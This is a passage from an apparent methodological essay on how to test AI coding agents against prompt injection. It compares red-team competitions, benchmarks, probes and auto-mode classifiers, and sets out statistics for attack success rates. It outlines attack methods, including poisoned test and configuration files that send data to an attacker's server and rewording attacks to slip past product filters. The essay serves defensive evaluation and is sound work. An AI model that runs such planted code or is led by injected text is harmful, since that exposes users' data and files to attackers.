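| Attackers | 464 people of mixed experience | Expert attackers | Automated tool |
| Attempts | 271,588, spread as participants chose | Not given | 200 per scenario, 8,000 per model setting |
| Feedback | The agent's responses, and a verdict on request | Direct interaction with the models | Results on earlier models; use of the new model's responses unclear |
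| Time | Three weeks | One week | Not given |
| Cost | $40,000 in prizes | Prize pool of unstated size | Not given |
| Stopping rule | End of the competition | One successful submission per person, scenario and model | 200 attempts per scenario |

**Attempt budget.** A small budget can end a test before anyone finds the best attack. In the competition, successes against several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. The researchers think this may be when participants discovered effective strategies and started reusing them. A test that stopped at 3,000 attempts per model would have missed this rise. The tester should give every agent the same fixed budget and report how many scenarios the attackers had broken at several points during the test.

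Participants in the competition could see how the agent responded before asking for a verdict. They requested verdicts on only 67,634 of their attempts, and 12.8 per cent of those succeeded, four times the rate for all attempts. An attempt that nobody submitted counted as a failure even if it would have succeeded. Testers therefore need to state what attackers could see and which attempts the success rate includes.

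One person contributed the largest group of near-identical successful attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, several models might have looked safer. The published margin of error for coding, 2.41 to 2.62 per cent, is probably far too narrow, because it appears to treat every attempt as independent even though a few people made most of them. Anonymised results for each attacker would show how far the best were ahead of the rest.

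The choice of attacks can affect the measured success rate as much as the attackers' skill does. In the competition, 0.5 per cent of all attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, while the collected successful attacks worked against it 2.5 per cent of the time. The Decoder reported a 4.7 per cent success rate for single attempts against the same model, but that figure comes from another Gray Swan benchmark, which used different scenarios and attacks described as very strong.

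The competition paid about $4.60 in prizes per successful attack. The 2025 competition paid about $2.80 ($171,800 for 62,000 successes; Gray Swan, 2025). These amounts leave out computing costs and most of the participants' time. Working time is easier to interpret. If an attempt takes five minutes, the average participant would need about 17 hours for one success against Opus 4.5 and about one hour against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are averages, and most of the time and money may go into finding the first attack that works. A tester should therefore also record the time and money spent before the first success in each scenario.

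**Stopping rule.** The attempt-level rate depends on whether attackers continue after their first success. The competition's organisers removed only exact duplicates, so small changes to a working attack could add to the total. The bounty limited this by accepting only one successful submission per person for each scenario and model. The tester has to set the stopping rule before the test begins, because someone who can stop at any time can choose a moment that makes the agent look good or bad.

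### Realism and repeatability

Adaptive tests imitate a determined attacker better than static ones do, but they are not fully realistic. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the target's setup and risk detection with each attempt. These limits are less reassuring for coding agents, because attackers can practise on a private copy. Hiding the models' names, as the competition and the bounty did, makes the comparison fairer but prevents such practice.

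When attackers adapt, nobody can repeat the test exactly. Attackers learn, and the same attack can fail on a second try. The researchers report only that at least half of the successful attacks worked again, even against the more robust models. They also gave each AI company the attacks on its own models, which helps the company fix weaknesses but makes those attacks less useful for testing later versions. Gray Swan has held further rounds in 2026, and the organisers plan new scenarios for each one. A lower attack success rate in a later round could therefore reflect better models, harder scenarios or weaker attackers.

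Totals from different competitions are also hard to compare. About 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded in the 2025 competition and 3.2 per cent in the later one, but the models, scenarios and success criteria had all changed, so the similar totals do not mean that security stayed the same. Results for one developer's models can be just as hard to compare over time. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment succeeded, whereas Shade later succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03 per cent of attempts. The attacker and scenarios were not the same, so these results do not show that the newer model is less secure.

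Freezing the attacks makes the test repeatable again, but the attacks no longer adapt. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) presents an automated attacker and reports results on a frozen benchmark. On its 30 ordinary prompt injection cases, attacks succeeded against Codex in 23.3 per cent and against Claude Code in 16.7 per cent. Anyone can rerun these cases on a new version of an agent to see whether a known weakness has returned. But the two products differ by only two cases, and neither rate measures how often an attacker could succeed by continuing to adapt.

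A tester can combine adaptive attacks with a fixed set. All the agents should first face the same attackers over the same period, with the same budget for each agent. The tester then saves the successful attacks unchanged and runs each one several times on every agent. The tester reports each agent's results against attacks that originally beat it separately from its results against attacks that beat other agents. The success rate of the adaptive attacks shows what these attackers could do in the time they had, and the saved attacks can be rerun to test later versions of the agents.

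Including the same unchanged agent in every round would also make rounds easier to compare. Suppose attackers succeed against this reference agent in 4 per cent of attempts one year and 8 per cent the next, and against a new agent in 4 per cent of attempts in the second year. Because the reference agent has not changed, the second round must have been harder, and in that round the new agent was attacked successfully half as often as the reference agent. Comparing only the two 4 per cent figures would miss this improvement. The method works only if the reference agent remains available and its weaknesses are typical, since a newly discovered attack that happens to affect only the reference agent would make every newer agent look better.

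## Separating the model from the product around it

To keep a reference agent unchanged, a tester has to preserve its whole configuration: the model and its reasoning effort, the harness and its version, the permission mode, the safeguards, the user's instructions and any installed skills. Changing any of these can change the attack success rate, so a test of "Claude" or "Codex" is a test of one configuration.

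The harness affects how many tasks a model completes even when nobody is attacking. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of 77 everyday digital tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 32.5 per cent in Codex, 22.1 per cent in Goose, 20.8 per cent in Pi and 13.0 per cent in Qwen Code. An agent that completes fewer tasks may also encounter fewer planted attacks.

### Changing one factor at a time

The cleanest way to separate a model's effect from its harness's is to run every model in every harness. *Skill Roulette* (2026), which measures how often agents use their skills, does this with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi. This design allows comparisons of one model across the four harnesses and of both models within the same harness.

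Other settings have to stay the same too. *Skill Roulette* kept each model at one effort setting in every harness, so effort can't explain a difference between harnesses. But Sonnet ran at medium effort and GPT-6.1 Sol at low, which could explain part of a difference between the models. In *EverydayBench*, GPT-6 Sol completed 39.0 per cent of tasks in Codex and 32.5 per cent in Qwen Code. It ran at high effort in Codex and medium in Qwen Code, so the harness may not be the cause of the difference.

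Testers sometimes have to set up two harnesses differently to give both agents the same input. *Skill Roulette* put identical skill files in different folders because Claude Code loads skills from a different folder than the other three harnesses do. It also needed an outside service to translate between model and harness when it ran OpenAI's model in Claude Code and Anthropic's in Codex, and that service could also affect the result.

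The tester should give every configuration identical copies of the project, the attack and the request, with the same permissions and time limits. The tester should also run all the configurations over the same period, in case a vendor changes a hosted model, and repeat each scenario several times. Even then, swapping the harness changes the system prompt, the tools and the permission checks at once. To find out which of them matters, the tester has to change each one separately within a single harness.

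The effect of a harness can depend on the model. Chang and colleagues tested their misleading variable names on ten models. The attack's average success rate was 29.8 per cent in OpenCode, 21.9 per cent in Claude Code and 15.3 per cent in Codex. For Gemma-4-31B the rates were much further apart, at 75.0, 30.0 and 11.8 per cent. But GPT-5.4-mini was less vulnerable in OpenCode (5.0 per cent) than in Claude Code (12.0 per cent). The comparison isn't fully controlled, because some models had a larger supply of files that had passed the researchers' trial.

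The effect also depends on the attack. *CARI* (2026) took attacks that worked in mini-SWE-agent, the basic harness used in INFUSE, and tried them in commercial products. The success rate fell from 84.7 to 61.3 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, and from 98.0 to 58.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. Attacks that collected the machine's IP address or cleared the agent's history still worked every time, while attacks that changed file permissions or added a remote-login key never worked in either product. The attacks whose success rates fell most contained openly security-sensitive commands, so the products may have reacted to the wording rather than the goal. An attacker who rewrote these attacks for each product might do better.

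### CIPR: varying the task, the wording and the skills

The benchmark in *Beyond the Payload*, called CIPR, varies the user's choices. It uses 20 real projects, five each in Python, JavaScript, C and Java. The user asks the agent to install and run the project, run its tests, fix a bug or add a feature. The researchers poisoned a configuration file for the installation task and a test file for the other three. Half the attacks put the harmful code in that file, and half put it in a separate script that the file calls.

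The researchers sorted 635 real requests from social media into 15 styles to vary the wording of the tasks. They compared a neutral baseline with three of these styles: chatty and vague, very short, and full of typing errors. The agent had no added skills, ordinary skills, or ordinary skills plus security rules. Combining four tasks, four wordings, three skill settings, 20 projects and two versions of the attack gives 1,920 test cases.

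An attack counted as successful if the target data reached a server that stood in for the attacker's. GPT-4o judged whether the agent had warned the user, and its verdicts agreed well with human reviewers' on a sample of 192 runs (kappa 0.83). The agent could run any command without approval. The main results are for Codex with GPT-5.4.

| | Attack success | Alert rate | Task completed | Completed without compromise |
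|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install and run | 24.9% | 34.9% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Run tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 68.7% | 34.9% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 48.3% | 44.7% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 45.8% | 36.7% |
| Baseline wording | 25.8% | 12.7% | 62.3% | 42.5% |
| Chatty and vague | 21.1% | 11.9% | 58.0% | 41.5% |
| Very short | 20.5% | 10.6% | 54.7% | 40.5% |
| Typing errors | 26.5% | 11.9% | 61.4% | 41.8% |
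| No skills | 22.6% | 10.5% | 64.3% | 46.3% |
| Ordinary skills | 25.5% | 10.1% | 55.8% | 37.1% |
| Skills and security rules | 22.3% | 14.8% | 57.2% | 41.2% |

Attacks succeeded about five times as often when the user asked for a test run as when the user asked for a bug fix. In this kind of attack, the harmful code runs whenever something runs the poisoned file, so the agent doesn't have to obey an instruction or even read the file. In the installation runs without skills, the published rates imply that attacks succeeded in about half of the roughly 22 runs where the agent never read the poisoned file, compared with 26.4 per cent of the runs where it did. A developer who ran the same files by hand would have been exposed to the same theft.

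**Wording.** Very short requests lowered the attack success rate by about 5 percentage points. The paper gives two conflicting explanations. One is that a vague request makes the agent explore more and discover the poisoned file, and the other is that it makes the agent do less. The results fit the second, since the agent completed fewer tasks and gave slightly fewer warnings. In one matched pair of runs, the agent given the short request made 37 tool calls instead of 52 and never reached the poisoned tests. The share of tasks completed without compromise hardly varied with wording, so short requests are not a useful protection.

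The effect of wording may also be smaller than it looks. The researchers chose these three styles because they stood out in a pilot, where short requests lowered attack success by 10.6 points and typing errors raised it by 7.3. In the main experiment, the differences shrank to 5.3 and 0.7 points, as we would expect if the pilot result were partly due to chance.

Agents warned the user far more often during installation than during test runs. The researchers suggest this is because agents treat a configuration file as something to check and a test file as something to run. Adding security rules to ordinary skills raised the alert rate from 10.1 to 14.8 per cent, but attack success fell only from 25.5 to 22.3 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Warnings often came after the harmful code had run.

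### GPT-5.4 in Codex and OpenCode

The researchers also ran GPT-5.4 in OpenCode without skills. The model, projects and attacks were the same as in the Codex runs, so the results can be used to compare the two harnesses.

| Task | Codex, baseline wording | OpenCode, baseline wording | Codex, all wordings | OpenCode, all wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run tests | 51.3% | 11.8% | 44.7% | 13.1% |
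| Install and run | 31.0% | 17.1% | 29.6% | 12.2% |
| Add a feature | 10.0% | 5.6% | 11.9% | 5.0% |
| Fix a bug | 5.0% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 0.6% |

The gap between Codex and OpenCode for test runs is too large to be chance. With the baseline wording, the percentages correspond to 20 successes in 39 runs in Codex and 4 in 34 in OpenCode. For installation, they correspond to 13 in 42 and 6 in 35. Chance could produce that difference, but the installation gap over all four wordings is clear.

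It is less clear that OpenCode's protections caused the gap. Both harnesses let the agent act without approval. *Beyond the Payload* gives their versions, Codex 0.130.0 and OpenCode 1.1.44, but not the reasoning effort used with either. If their default efforts differed, the comparison changed both the harness and the reasoning effort.

Completion rates also differed. GPT-5.4 completed 36.8 per cent of its tasks in Codex and 20.6 per cent in OpenCode, and an agent that gives up before running the tests never triggers the attack. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-5 on a set of hacking challenges. Codex solved 70 in each of two passes and OpenCode solved 57 and 54, partly because OpenCode stopped exploring earlier on many failed attempts. In CIPR, completion was 1.8 times as high in Codex as in OpenCode, while attack success was 2.9 times as high. If attack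 success rose in proportion to completion, the difference in completion would explain only part of the gap in attack success, but the paper doesn't show whether the relationship is proportional.

The completion figures are also doubtful. For what appear to be the same Codex runs, with identical attack and alert rates, the task completion rate is 64.3 per cent in one table and 36.8 per cent in another. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had an attack success rate of only 6.6 per cent, but it completed none of its 610 tasks, which suggests a fault in the completion check or the set-up. The same doubt applies to the completion columns in the first table.

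CIPR therefore shows that GPT-5.4 was compromised much less often in the OpenCode configuration, but not that OpenCode protects its users better. A tester could settle this by replacing the harmful code with a harmless marker and counting how often each agent runs the file during normal work. If OpenCode ran the marker as often as Codex but still blocked more attacks, it could be credited with better protection, though only against this kind of attack. Bagmar and Saraf found with malicious packages that the harness that does better against one attack can do worse against another.

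### Filters on incoming text

Anthropic's coding test offers a cleaner comparison because it keeps the model and scenarios fixed and changes one safeguard, a set of probes. The probes inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. The table shows results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, with thinking on and 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios.

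| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 | 15 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 | 11 |

For Opus 5, the probes reduced successful attacks from about 45 to about 14 in 8,000 attempts. Anthropic tested seven combinations of model and thinking mode, including those with thinking turned off, and in six of them the probes cut the share of attempts that succeeded by 55 to 76 per cent. Such a consistent reduction is unlikely to be due to chance.

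With Mythos 5, attackers broke more scenarios when the probes were on. Chance is a more likely explanation than the probes, since a filter is unlikely to help an attacker. One success in 200 attempts is enough to break a scenario, so a scenario with a small weakness may break in one test and not in another. Suppose 15 scenarios had a 0.5 per cent chance of success per attempt and the other 25 had none. Each of the 15 would break in 63 per cent of tests, and two identical tests would typically differ by two or three broken scenarios. Anthropic discounts a similar rise in its computer-use test, where the attack success rate for Opus 5 without thinking rose from 0.39 to 0.43 per cent with the probes on, a difference of one success in 2,800 attempts.

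The number of broken scenarios may have risen for Mythos 5 by chance, but the reason the probes prevented so few attacks on that model is less clear. The probes may miss the kinds of attacks that succeeded against it. Repeating both tests and publishing the results for each scenario would help to check these explanations.

Anthropic tuned the attacker, Shade, on earlier models, but doesn't say whether the probes were on at the time. If they were off, an attacker who could practise against the probes might get more attacks through, as Nasr and colleagues found with other defences.

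In its browser test, Anthropic turned on auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Attack success fell from 3.70 per cent to zero for Opus 5 with thinking, and from 29.7 per cent to zero for Mythos 5. Anthropic says the two layers fail independently, but the test can't confirm this because Anthropic switched both on together. If each layer alone let through 10 per cent of attacks, the two together would let through 1 per cent if they failed independently, and more if the same attacks tended to evade both. A tester would need to run each layer separately to find out whether they fail independently.

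### Preventing an attack and limiting its damage

Some safeguards make the model less likely to attempt a harmful action. Others stop the action or limit what it can achieve.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | Whether the model acts on planted text | The filter flags harmless documentation |
| Written security rules | Whether the model chooses to act | The model refuses or questions ordinary work |
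| Approval prompt or command classifier | Whether a requested action runs | Interruptions and false blocks |
| Sandbox | Which files and programs a running command can reach | Tasks that need other files fail |
| Network limits | Whether data can leave and harmful code can arrive | The agent can't install packages or look things up |

Sandboxes and network limits lower the measured rate only if the tester counts completed attacks instead of attempts. CIPR counts only data that reached the attacker's server, so a complete network block would have reduced its success rate to zero even if the agent had run the poisoned file every time. Malicious code run this way could still have deleted or changed the user's files.

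Written rules are much weaker than controls that the harness enforces. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules in CLAUDE.md, the project instruction file for Claude Code. An automated classifier estimated that built-in controls could enforce 16.6 per cent of the rules, and a comparison with human labels showed that this estimate was too high. Most of the rules therefore work only if the model follows them. For example, a permission rule can block a particular command or file, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it doesn't inspect what the agent is committing.

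Every safeguard can also interfere with legitimate work, and small error rates add up over a long task. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, a task with 40 actions has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false block. The agent may then find another route, ask the user for help or leave the task unfinished. Anthropic's coding results show the benefit of the probes but not how often they flag harmless text.

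To measure how much each safeguard hinders normal work, a tester can run tasks that contain no attack, with and without the safeguard, and compare false blocks, task completion and time taken. CIPR's share of tasks completed without compromise is also useful, because a safeguard that blocks attacks only by preventing the agent from finishing its work will not raise that share.

### What to record, and when a result expires

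*Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which compares how well two agents improve a machine-learning system, includes a good example of a configuration record. The record lists the version, model, effort, permission mode, budget, hardware and a fingerprint of the data. It shows that Claude Code ran with its permission checks off, while Codex could write only to its workspace. In a security test, that difference alone could determine which product looked safer.

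A study should also record any exceptions, such as running one model in a different version of the product. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested Claude models in version 2.1.206 of Claude Code, but that version could not run Opus 5. The study used version 2.1.220 for that model only, recorded the change and excluded the failed requests. In an attack test, counting those failures as ordinary runs would have made Opus 5 look perfectly resistant.

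Every published success rate should come with these settings:

| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning effort and the service that supplied it |
| Harness | Name, version, any changes to its system prompt, and whether it ran interactively |
| Permissions | Permission mode, who or what answered approval requests, and whether the tester accepted an opening trust dialog |
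| Isolation | Sandbox, network access, and the files and credentials within reach |
| Safeguards | Each filter and classifier, and whether it was on |
| Instructions | The user's exact request and any project instruction files |
| Add-ons | Skills, plug-ins, connected tools and stored memory, with versions |
| Limits and dates | Time, step and spending limits, test dates, and runs excluded because of errors |

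A study that reports only "default settings" leaves the mode it tested unclear, because the default depends on the date, the subscription plan and how the session starts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode on three subscription plans in late August 2026 and on every plan by 12 November. But sessions that a program starts through the non-interactive command still begin in Manual mode. A tester who automates the runs this way and accepts the default will therefore test a different mode from the one most people see when they open the product.

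Updates can also create new routes for attack. The handbook's November revisions note that Claude Code reads AGENTS.md if a project has no CLAUDE.md, and that a plug-in can include code that runs inside Claude Code. A test that covered neither route provides little evidence about the security of a version that has both. Between the handbook's checks in August and November, Claude Code's version number rose from 2.1.246 to 2.1.322, or 76 steps in 78 days.

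An old result remains valid for the configuration the tester recorded, but it may not apply to newer versions. Since repeating the full test after every update would be impractical, a tester can rerun a small set of saved attacks and clean tasks each time, and repeat the full test when the model, the default permissions or the files the harness loads have changed. Regular reruns are useful even when the version number stays the same, because a vendor can change a hosted model or filter without updating the software on the user's machine.

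## Judging how much a test result proves

A test gives only an estimate, even with a complete record of its configuration. Some attempts would turn out differently on a repeat, and the rate would change with a different set of scenarios. An evaluation published in August 2026, in which no attack on Claude Code's auto mode succeeded, shows how to calculate this uncertainty and what the calculation leaves out.

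### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an evaluation that the company commissioned from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. The firm tested theAI coding agents Claude Code (version 2.1.205) and Codex (version 0.144.5), the public versions available on 17 July 2026. It ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which it had withheld from Anthropic, 10 times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data, financial fraud or stolen credentials.

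| Product and mode | Model | Attack success | Successes implied by the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | Latest Claude models | 0.09% on average | 2 of 2,160 |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

Anthropic says that none of "the 720 attack attempts" succeeded against the three models, which could mean 720 attempts per model or 720 in total. The other rates suggest 720 per model. Both Codex rates correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 720. If the Claude models had shared 720 attempts in bypass mode, the smallest possible rate above zero would have been 0.14 per cent, from a single success, so the average could not have been 0.09 per cent.

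The absence of successful attacks in auto mode is weak evidence that auto mode itself helps. With the safeguards off (bypass mode), the models still resisted all but about 2 of 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. If auto mode made no difference, there would still be a one in four chance that both successes fell in bypass mode.

### What zero successes can rule out

A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. The tester looks for the highest p that would still produce this result 5 per cent of the time:

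upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 720 attempts, the 95 per cent upper bound is 0.42 per cent. "95 per cent" means that the true rate would lie below the calculated bound in at least 95 of 100 such tests.

The more familiar margin of error is useless when the observed rate is zero. It depends on √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), which is then also zero, implying perfect certainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such approximations for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. Exact methods for small samples have existed for decades, and *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that applies them to language model test results.

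The formula also assumes that all 720 attempts were independent, but Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If every attack either always works on a given agent or never does, repeating a scenario adds no information. The test then has only 72 independent results, and the upper bound rises to 4.1 per cent.

Either bound can be correct, depending on the question. The 0.42 per cent bound is right for the average success rate on these particular 72 scenarios, as long as the runs do not affect each other, even if some scenarios are easier to attack than others. The 4.1 per cent bound is the safe one for similar scenarios that Trajectory Labs might have used instead. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction for ordinary benchmarks. In ExecutiveGov's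 summary, "benchmark accuracy" refers to a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" to a broader population of similar ones. Somebody choosing an agent normally needs the generalized figure, because attackers will not restrict themselves to the 72 scenarios.

Testing three Claude models does not improve the bound for any one of them. The total rises to 2,160 attempts, but the number of scenarios is still 72.

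Both bounds also describe a single attempt. An agent with a 0.4 per cent chance of being compromised on each attempt in every scenario would still have about a 6 per cent chance of passing this test without a failure. An attacker who made 200 independent attempts at each scenario would compromise that agent in 55 per cent of the scenarios.

### Repeated runs of the same scenario

Real results usually lie between the two extremes, since an attack that worked once is more likely than average to work again but may not work every time. Statisticians describe the resulting loss of information with the design effect:

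design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. The correlation is 0 if one run gives no information about the next, and 1 if all runs of a scenario have the same result. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information.

With 10 runs and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 720 attempts give about as much information as 131 independent ones. If none of them succeed, the upper bound on the success rate is about 2.3 per cent.

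The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and there is little evidence on the right value for attacks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran agents up to 64 times on each question in GAIA, a set of tasks that need reasoning and tools. The correlation ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. 720 attempts would give as much information as 193 independent ones at the lowest correlation and 90 at the highest.

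Attacks that rarely succeed can have a much lower correlation. In Anthropic's coding test of Opus 5, the pattern that fits the results (13 scenarios with a 1.7 per cent chance per attempt and 27 with none) implies a correlation of only about 0.01. But with 200 attempts per scenario, even that gives a design effect of 3.3, so the 8,000 attempts provide only as much information as about 2,400 independent ones.

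We can't estimate the correlation from Claude's results in auto mode, because every run had the same outcome. We could estimate it from the Codex runs, but Anthropic did not publish results for each scenario. If Codex's 720 attempts in Auto-review were independent, the 95 per cent interval around its 5.83 per cent rate would run from 4.3 to 7.8 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, it would run from about 3 to 11 per cent.

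Adding scenarios is therefore a better use of a fixed number of runs than repeating old ones. At a correlation of 0.5, running 360 scenarios twice each would be worth 480 independent attempts, while running 720 scenarios once each would be worth 720. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) 68 per cent lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. But new attack scenarios take more work to write than repeats take to run, and without repeats a tester cannot see whether an attack works reliably or only occasionally.

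Published error margins often ignore this. Mustahsan and colleagues themselves recommend a formula that divides by the total number of runs, which makes the margin too small for generalising to new tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers in this way. He also shows that, on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

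Scenarios can also be related, like IssueTrojanBench's 696 variants of six issues. If several scenarios share a project, a template or an attacker's trick, the tester should treat them as one unit.

### Attacks outside the sample

The figures of 0.42 and 4.1 per cent apply only to the kinds of attack that Trajectory Labs included. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a success rate as an estimate of a quantity defined by the threat model, which covers the attacks the attacker is likely to use. More runs make the estimate more precise but do not change the quantity being estimated. Ten times as many scenarios of the same kinds would lower the 4.1 per cent bound to about 0.4 per cent, but would still leave new kinds of attack untested.

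Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks in this evaluation against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the results. The rates therefore measure how well attacks transfer from that model, not what an attacker could achieve by practising on Opus 5 in auto mode or on Codex. The tests also used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, without the safeguards in the vendors' own browser extensions.

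The day after Anthropic's post, Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, asked for more independent confirmation. Willison (2026) doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which ordinary-looking setup instructions lead the agent to a malicious package. Anthropic does not mention package installation in its description of the 72 scenarios.

According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported on 26 August 2026 that an attack outside the tested set had compromised Opus 5 in auto mode. The attack succeeded in 3 of 5 runs in two configurations and 4 of 5 in another. In an update on 30 August, Willison agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had not followed any malicious instruction. Rehberger's result is therefore compatible with Trajectory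 Labs' finding of no successful prompt injections.

Five runs give only a rough rate. The exact 95 per cent interval is about 15 to 95 per cent for 3 successes in 5 and 28 to 99 per cent for 4 in 5. These intervals overlap so much that the runs cannot show whether one configuration works better than another. (They allow for error in both directions, whereas the bound for zero successes allows for it only upwards.) The usual margin-of-error formula would give 17 to 103 per cent for 3 in 5, but a rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. Pooling all 15 runs gives 38 to 88 per cent, but this assumes that the three configurations work equally often. Rehberger cautioned that these were small samples and not a general success rate.

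The samples are small but large enough to show that this attack differs from those in the evaluation. If the attack worked only 4.1 per cent of the time, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would be less than one in a thousand. The two results show that Claude Code in auto mode resisted one broad set of prompt injections very well but was often vulnerable to at least one attack of another kind.

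These results do not give an overall success rate for real attackers, which depends on how often attackers use each kind of attack. If one attack in ten resembled Rehberger's, and those attacks worked 60 per cent of the time, the overall rate would be 6 per cent even if all the others failed. Attackers would probably use the kind that worked more often once they learned which it was.

### How many trials a comparison needs

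Before comparing two agents, a tester can calculate how many trials would reveal a difference of a given size. The usual standard is 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level. This means that the test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and a 5 per cent chance of reporting one when the agents are equally vulnerable. For true success rates p₁ and p₂, Miller's general formula reduces to:

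trials per agent = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

To tell 2 per cent from 3 per cent, the tester needs 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001, or about 3,800 independent trials for each agent. The table also applies the formula to larger differences. The last column shows how many scenarios each agent would need if the tester ran every scenario 10 times and the correlation between runs was 0.5.

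| True success rates | Independent trials per agent | Scenarios per agent, with 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 3% | 3,800 | 2,100 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 630 |
| 2% and 6% | 370 | 205 |
| 2% and 10% | 134 | 74 |

On these assumptions, a test the size of Trajectory Labs' could reliably distinguish an agent with a 2 per cent attack success rate from one with 10 per cent, but would usually miss smaller differences. CodeIPI is even smaller, with 35 planted instructions. Finding no difference between two agents in a test this small is not evidence that they are equally secure.

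Detecting a given difference between two agents takes fewer trials when both have low attack success rates, because low rates vary less from test to test. Telling 0.1 per cent from 1.1 per cent takes about 930 independent trials per agent. Smaller differences take many more trials, and telling 0.1 per cent from 0.2 per cent takes about 23,500 per agent.

### Comparing agents on the same scenarios

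A tester can often use fewer trials by giving both agents the same scenarios and comparing their results scenario by scenario. Attacks are harder in some scenarios than others, whichever agent is the target, and pairing the results this way removes that shared variation from the comparison. By Miller's formula, if two models' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. Pairing requires no extra testing if the tester already planned to use the same scenarios for both agents.

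When each result has only two possible outcomes, McNemar's test compares two sets of results on the same cases by counting the cases in which exactly one of the two succeeded. Anthropic's post describes a paired comparison of this kind. An outside research company hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic then compared each tester's decision with auto mode's decision on the same command.

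| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The 137 and 110 cases in which auto mode and the testers agreed do not show which is better. In the other 806 cases, auto mode made the safer decision 800 times, far more than chance could explain. The clustering problem could still affect the size of the gap, because Anthropic does not say how many different commands the testers saw. If there were only a few, auto mode's 89 per cent would rest on a few decisions repeated many times. The study also took place in a test environment, where people may have been less careful than with their own projects.

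The same method shows why results for each scenario matter in the comparison between Claude Code and Codex. Attacks succeeded 42 times against Codex in Auto-review and never against Claude Code in auto mode. Because no scenario had more than 10 runs, the 42 successes must have come from at least 5 scenarios, and could have come from as many as 42. If the agents were equally vulnerable, each scenario in which their results differed would be equally likely to favour either agent. Five such scenarios would all favour the same agent 6.25 per cent of the time (2 × 0.5⁵), just above the usual 5 per cent threshold, and six would do so 3.1 per cent of the time. The 42-to-0 result would therefore be inconclusive if the successes came from only five scenarios, though they probably came from more.

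Resampling by scenario is a more general way to account for repeated runs. The tester draws 72 scenarios at random from the original 72, allowing repeats, and keeps all 10 results for each. The tester then calculates the rate for this new set and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the rates form the interval. To compare two agents, the tester keeps both agents' results for each drawn scenario and calculates the difference between their rates instead.

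If the 42 successful attacks on Codex came from five scenarios, in four of which the attack succeeded every time, this method would give an interval of roughly 1 to 12 per cent. If they came from 42 different scenarios, the interval would be roughly 5 to 7 per cent. Drawing individual attempts instead of whole scenarios would give the same interval in both cases.

Resampling doesn't work if an agent was never compromised, because every new set also has a rate of zero. The tester has to use the exact bound instead. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that resampled intervals perform poorly on small evaluations in general.

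### Making many comparisons

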